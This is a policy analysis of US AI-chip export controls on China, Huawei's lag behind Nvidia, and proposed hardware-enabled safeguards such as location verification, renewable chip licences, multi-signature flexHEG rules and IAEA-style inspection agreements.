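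The controls on equipment and memory, by contrast, slow replacement. They leave Huawei with more orders than it can fill, since SMIC cannot buy the best lithography machines and foreign memory is hard to get. Without any controls, Chinese chipmakers would probably have better factories and fewer customers. A ban on finished chips with no limits on equipment would have sped up replacement the most. Washington restricted both, which raised China's demand for its own chips but limited how many it could make and how good they could be.

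### How much the controls have delayed China

Supporters of the controls mainly cite China's lag in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the maximum permitted exports would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its expected 2026 level.

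Such forecasts can go out of date quickly. The Institute for Progress expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, though it still has to make the chip in volume. The forecast was probably about this chip, because Huawei plans for it to double the 950's performance, which would bring it to about the H200's level.

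None of these figures measures the delay that the controls caused. Huawei was behind before 2022 and would probably still be behind without the controls, so their effect is the difference between today's gap and the gap that would exist without them, which nobody has observed. Beijing also caused part of the shortage by holding up purchases of the H200. BIS had approved roughly 880,000 of these chips, which would have matched the computing power of Huawei's entire output for the year, since an H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100.

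Critics look at the models instead, where the gap is much smaller. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute. Chatham House argues that Chinese developers have adapted to the shortage by using more efficient methods, and it compares DeepSeek with Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone that surprised American officials. The Cairo Review makes a similar case and adds that the controls cost Western chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars.

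But only two of the 22 notable models that Chinese companies had developed by 2025 were trained on domestic hardware, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled. Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American ones. The short lag is therefore better evidence of gaps in the controls than of how well China could do with its own hardware. A chip shortage also harms Chinese companies in ways that test scores don't measure. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes them having to choose between better models now and less exposure to sanctions later.

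The November rule could settle some of this. ChinaTalk's article estimates that ending China's access to rented chips would add about six months to the US lead, provided the Commerce Department enforces the rule. If Washington ends the rentals and Chinese models fall further behind over the next year or two, compute was the limit. If they keep pace, the critics are right that better methods can make up for missing chips.

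China could exceed a safety agreement's compute limit long before it catches up with Nvidia. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 output is 88,000 H100-equivalents. Running together at full speed, they would reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations from the earlier example in about 13 days. Real clusters are much slower, and DeepSeek's failure with R2 shows how hard it is to train on Ascend, but even at a tenth of full speed the run would take about four months. The controls can still keep China from matching the largest American training runs, but a limit of 10²⁶ operations would already need Beijing's consent.

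## Designs meant to keep a compute control to its safety purpose

China is unlikely to agree to a limit on training runs if the United States can use the same controls as a trade weapon. Allies that lost access to Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 have a similar worry. Some researchers want to design chips so that a control cannot do more than its owner promised. Others would rely on inspectors, treaties and laws.

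### Checking where a chip is

Location verification, the simplest hardware-enabled mechanism, measures roughly how far a chip is from a known place. A "landmark" server sends the chip a signal, the chip replies and proves its identity with a secret key in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there could not reply within 10 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the chip can't seem closer unless someone copies its key to another device.

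Modern AI chips can already prove their identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and the check has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. That makes the check the most mature of the hardware proposals. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. The company is under pressure over smuggling. On December 1, Jensen Huang acknowledged in closed testimony that some of its chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

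The chip maker installs the keys, but whoever runs the servers sees the results of the location check. If a government runs them, it can see who holds advanced chips and where, which is a panopticon effect. The check itself doesn't block anything, so a seller who finds a chip in the wrong country can only refuse to sell its owner more, which may not deter a smuggler.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also describe a stricter version in which a chip runs only if it can reach an approved landmark server nearby. They note that the servers' owner could then decide where chips work but could not single out individual customers. The owner could still cut off a rival country by withdrawing approval from every landmark near it.

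### Chips that need a renewable licence

A renewable licence would be a much stronger control. The chip would work only while it held a current permission signed with the issuer's secret key. A regulator could use this to disable stolen chips. Aarne and Petrie also see a use in treaties, since a government might hide a data centre by claiming that its chips had gone missing. If the licences for those chips verifiably lapsed, other countries could stop worrying about them.

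Requiring chips to have regularly renewed licences to run would remove a buyer's main protection against a cut-off, which is that installed chips keep working. Suppose a country has 500,000 advanced chips and buys 10,000 more each month. If the seller stops supplying it, after a year the country has 500,000 chips instead of 620,000, or 19% fewer. If each chip also needs a new licence every 30 days and the seller stops renewing them, the country has no working chips after a month.

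An issuer's power depends on how many signatures a renewal needs. If *n* governments hold keys and any *k* of them can renew a licence, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them must refuse before a chip stops. If any one of three governments can renew, the chip stops only when all three refuse. If all three must sign, any one of them can shut the chip down. Aarne and Petrie suggest the first arrangement to prevent abuse, and the second as a way to give countries that are behind in AI a veto over those that are ahead.

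A licence could also apply only to computations above a set size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) includes this among the possible rules. An issuer that refused to renew such a licence could stop a country from training a leading model, but could not switch off its hospitals' software. That would suit a safety control much better than a licence for the whole chip.

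There is no public sign that anyone had built renewable licences into AI chips by late 2026. The basic step, checking a digital signature, is routine. The hard part is stopping the chip's owner from removing the check, since the owner has physical possession of the chip and may be a state.

### Rules that several governments must sign

Petrie and colleagues propose a more general design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that handles everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train" without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also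 permanently disable the chip. Nobody could trigger this response remotely.

In the verification-only version, the chip's owner can run anything and chooses what to prove to others. A government that wants proof has to threaten ordinary penalties, such as ending chip sales. In the version with rules, the processor also blocks forbidden work, such as a very large training run that skips a safety test. The rules arrive as software updates, and the chip accepts an update only if several governments have signed it. Their keys go into the processor when the device is assembled.

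Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, to sign each new rule. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep running old rules. But one approver could then refuse to sign the next update and let everyone's chips lock, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules when the approvers disagree. They also suggest permanent guarantees that small clusters could run anything and that any workload the authorities had once approved would stay legal.

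Such a system could keep a limit on training runs to its purpose fairly well, since a chip can count operations. It would be much less useful against misuse, because a chip can't detect whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system intends to repair or exploit them. Someone outside the chip has to judge that, with the same discretion that let Commerce cut off Anthropic's foreign users.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could target one country with a general rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly there. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block such a rule. If there are ten votes and a new rule needs seven, four votes would be enough to block it.

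Petrie and colleagues say the full design needs several years of work on physical security and on methods of proving claims about a computation. Parts of it already exist. For example, Nvidia sells chips with "confidential computing", which encrypts data while the chip works on it and can prove how the chip is set up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the design through new hardware, additions to existing machines, or changes to firmware or software alone. An early version might rely on locks, seals and cameras. Petrie and colleagues expected demand for better versions to come partly from the security conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government has since rescinded.

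### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

China's reaction to the H20 shows how easily a buyer can become suspicious. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would license the chip again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors, or hidden ways to access or control a device. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door for remote access or control. Its security chief added a few days later that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

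The regulator published no technical evidence, and it had another motive, because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. The summons could have been a sincere warning, a pretext, or both. But Nvidia had no good way to prove its denial, because testing can rarely show that a chip has no hidden functions. There is also some reason to distrust American standards. Aarne and Petrie note that cryptographers have long speculated that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards.

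China summoned Nvidia when Washington had only discussed tracking, so a government may lose its buyers' trust just by proposing a safety mechanism. Chinese authorities have since made similar accusations about AI models. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of flaws that allegedly allowed American surveillance.

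The call for tracking came mainly from the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 alongside a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a congressional release, describes a requirement for location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that their existing security practices can count toward compliance. Both could be right if companies must verify where their chips go but can choose the method.

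The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Negotiators were still revising the language at the start of December, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described the tracking proposal as under consideration on December 3. An advocate for the chip bills said there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass.

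The Act aims to stop smuggling, so it would serve whatever purpose the underlying export controls serve. ZDNet Korea also reports that the commerce secretary could waive some of the Act's requirements if they harmed American competitiveness. Such a waiver would not depend on where the chips go, so it leaves a little room for the kind of drift in purpose seen in the H200 decision.

### Inspection in return for chips

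Countries that accept inspection will want something in return, and a reliable supply of chips is the obvious reward. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made a similar promise to customers who followed its rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear system to AI. National regulators would assess the largest training runs in advance. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards, check countries' compliance, and spread the benefits of AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries whose regulation the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced chips.

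The agency could start with modest checks, as the IAEA did when its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The chip agreement would begin with a unique number and a registry entry for every advanced chip, and later add records of who holds each one, random audits and on-chip functions. One method of checking sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an unreported training run will probably answer late, so the auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

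Belfield argues that the supply of AI chips is easier to control than nuclear supplies. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear exporters jointly control, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. The same concentration makes an agreement to bar uninspected countries from buying chips easy to misuse, because it does not oblige anyone to sell to inspected ones. To prevent this, exporting governments would have to give up the right to refuse a certified buyer for unrelated reasons, a right that Washington used in 2025 and 2026. They could back the promise with a stockpile in a neutral country, but it would need constant replacement because chips go out of date within a few years.

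Aarne and Petrie outline an agreement that would put large clusters under joint monitoring. Governments would register data centres, advanced chips, chip factories and some factory equipment, and inspectors would visit at random. A trusted party could install tamper-resistant cameras that show whether anyone is interfering with the machines without revealing what the machines are computing. Representatives of each bloc would also watch the production of the guarantee processors. If testers examined one finished device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices at that stage, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

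Inspectors may also see things that governments want to hide. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes fears among Chinese experts that joint testing could be used to spy on their companies. Beijing would probably consider access to a model's weights and code unacceptable, but a promise without such access would be hard to verify. A flexHEG could help because it reveals only whether a developer followed the rule. But many Chinese observers also doubt that an American commitment would survive a change of government, and better hardware can't resolve that doubt.

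MacCarthy suggests an easier start, with a neutral body that sets standards for cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorized auditors would test every country's models against those standards. Because the plan leaves out chips, it would not create a new chokepoint, but it also offers countries less in return for joining.

### Mandates, expiry dates and vetoes

A fixed mandate is a legal rule that limits a control to one purpose. The counter-terrorism rule for SWIFT data is a working example, although it governed the use of information and could not stop governments from cutting off banks. Congress is now trying to set the purpose of chip controls in law too. The Business Times argues that the bills in Congress would write the controls into law so that no president could trade them away. According to Lau and colleagues, the latest version of the AI Overwatch Act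 would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

This would prevent another bargain like the H200 decision, but it would also lock in a control on China alone, which China could not end by accepting safety inspections. To serve safety, a mandate would have to describe the danger and the conduct that ends the restriction, and apply to American developers too. Congress's fixed rule on satellites shows the risk of getting the description wrong, since it took more than fifteen years to correct.

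An expiry date forces the owner of a control to justify it again. Its effect depends on whether the restriction or the permission to use a chip expires. If the restriction expires, any government that can block renewal can end it, as any EU member could until December 2025 with the freeze on Russia's reserves. If the permission expires, whoever blocks renewal can stop the chip, so this kind of deadline is much more dangerous in the hands of one government. Any deadline also encourages bargaining, as Washington and Beijing have shown with their short extensions of the minerals truce.

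A shared veto has to protect the customer's access, which the EU's veto over SWIFT failed to do for Iran's banks in 2018. A licence that either of two governments can renew alone would protect that access, because the chip keeps running unless both refuse.

| Design | Who can add a target | Can someone trade relief for unrelated concessions? | Who can approve a new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Whoever runs the servers | Hardly, since the check stops nothing | Whoever runs the servers |
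| Licence from one government | That government, chip by chip | Yes, at every renewal | That government |
| Licence that any of several governments can renew | Only all of them together | Only if all of them refuse first | All of them |
| flexHEG, verification only | Any government, through its own penalties | Yes, outside the chip | The chip's owner decides what to prove |
| flexHEG with signed rules | All approvers together | Yes, an approver can sell its signature | All approvers |
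| Secure Chips Agreement | The agency, through its standards | Yes, unless suppliers must serve certified buyers | The agency and the exporting governments |
| Fixed mandate in law | The legislature | Only if the law allows waivers | The legislature |
| Expiry date | Whoever renews the control | Yes, at each deadline | Whoever renews the control |

None of these designs prevents bargaining entirely. If a new training rule needed China's signature, China might ask for lower tariffs in return, and a safety rule would again depend on a trade deal. But the joint designs prevent one government from imposing the bargain alone, which none of the arrangements behind the chip controls did.

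### Whether the owner could rewrite the rule anyway

Critics can object that a government with the power to enforce a rule can also change it. US companies designed most of the world's AI chips, and the United States has pressed SWIFT and ASML into following its policies even though both answer to other governments. If Washington disliked a shared system, it could threaten the other key holders or order Nvidia to make chips without the mechanism.

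Shared keys would make cutting off access slower, more visible and more expensive. In June 2026 one department cut off access to two models with a letter. Under a flexHEG agreement, the old rules would still apply to chips already in data centres, and to change them Washington would need either every approver's signature or a new generation of chips. Other countries would notice the new production and could respond. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state can make advanced chips alone. A treaty could also give current suppliers such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea a formal say over any chip without the mechanism.

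The strength of this reply depends on how independent the key holders and suppliers are. A key held by a government that relies on American protection is a weaker safeguard than one held by China. China would be hard to pressure, but it could also veto urgent safety rules. Aarne and Petrie concede that, when every approver must agree, the approver most willing to take risks sets the level of safety. The owner has to accept that loss of control to win trust, but in Clayton and colleagues' model it can still gain, because a limit on its power keeps users from leaving.

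Aarne and Petrie tried to calculate whether two rivals would stay in such an agreement. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of both losing the AI race and a catastrophe at 0. A country gains by secretly breaking the agreement if

W × (1 − d) × q > 1

where W is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first to cheat wins. With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, cheating pays only if q is above 74%. They think quick detection would keep it well below that. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56%.

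Their model leaves out drift, which is easy to add. If a country expects the other side to exploit the agreement, staying in is worth less than 1. At a value of 0.8, the country would cheat if it had a 59% chance of winning. Below about 0.68, it would rather race from an equal start than stay in. A safety agreement could therefore collapse even if cheating were always detected, because one side suspects that the agreement serves the other's advantage.

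Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only verify compliance would probably be more stable than one in which they enforce binding rules. If one state found a way round the rules on its own chips, it could refuse to sign any changes to them and leave its rival bound. When the chips only report, a state that catches the other cheating can respond at once.

Engineering papers can show whether a chip can prove its location, whether it will reject an update without the right signatures, and how many devices testers must examine to find a sabotaged batch, but not whether a government would refrain from using its key as leverage in a trade negotiation or let a rival's inspectors near its military data centres. The stability model's results depend heavily on its figures, which are assumptions about what states value.

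A small trial would provide better evidence. Petrie and colleagues point out that even a few prototype devices would let countries run AI model tests that other countries could verify. Washington and Beijing could try this on a model that neither considers sensitive, with both governments' signatures needed to start the test. If one withheld its signature over a tariff dispute, the other would learn, with little at stake, that its counterpart was willing to use the control for purposes other than safety.
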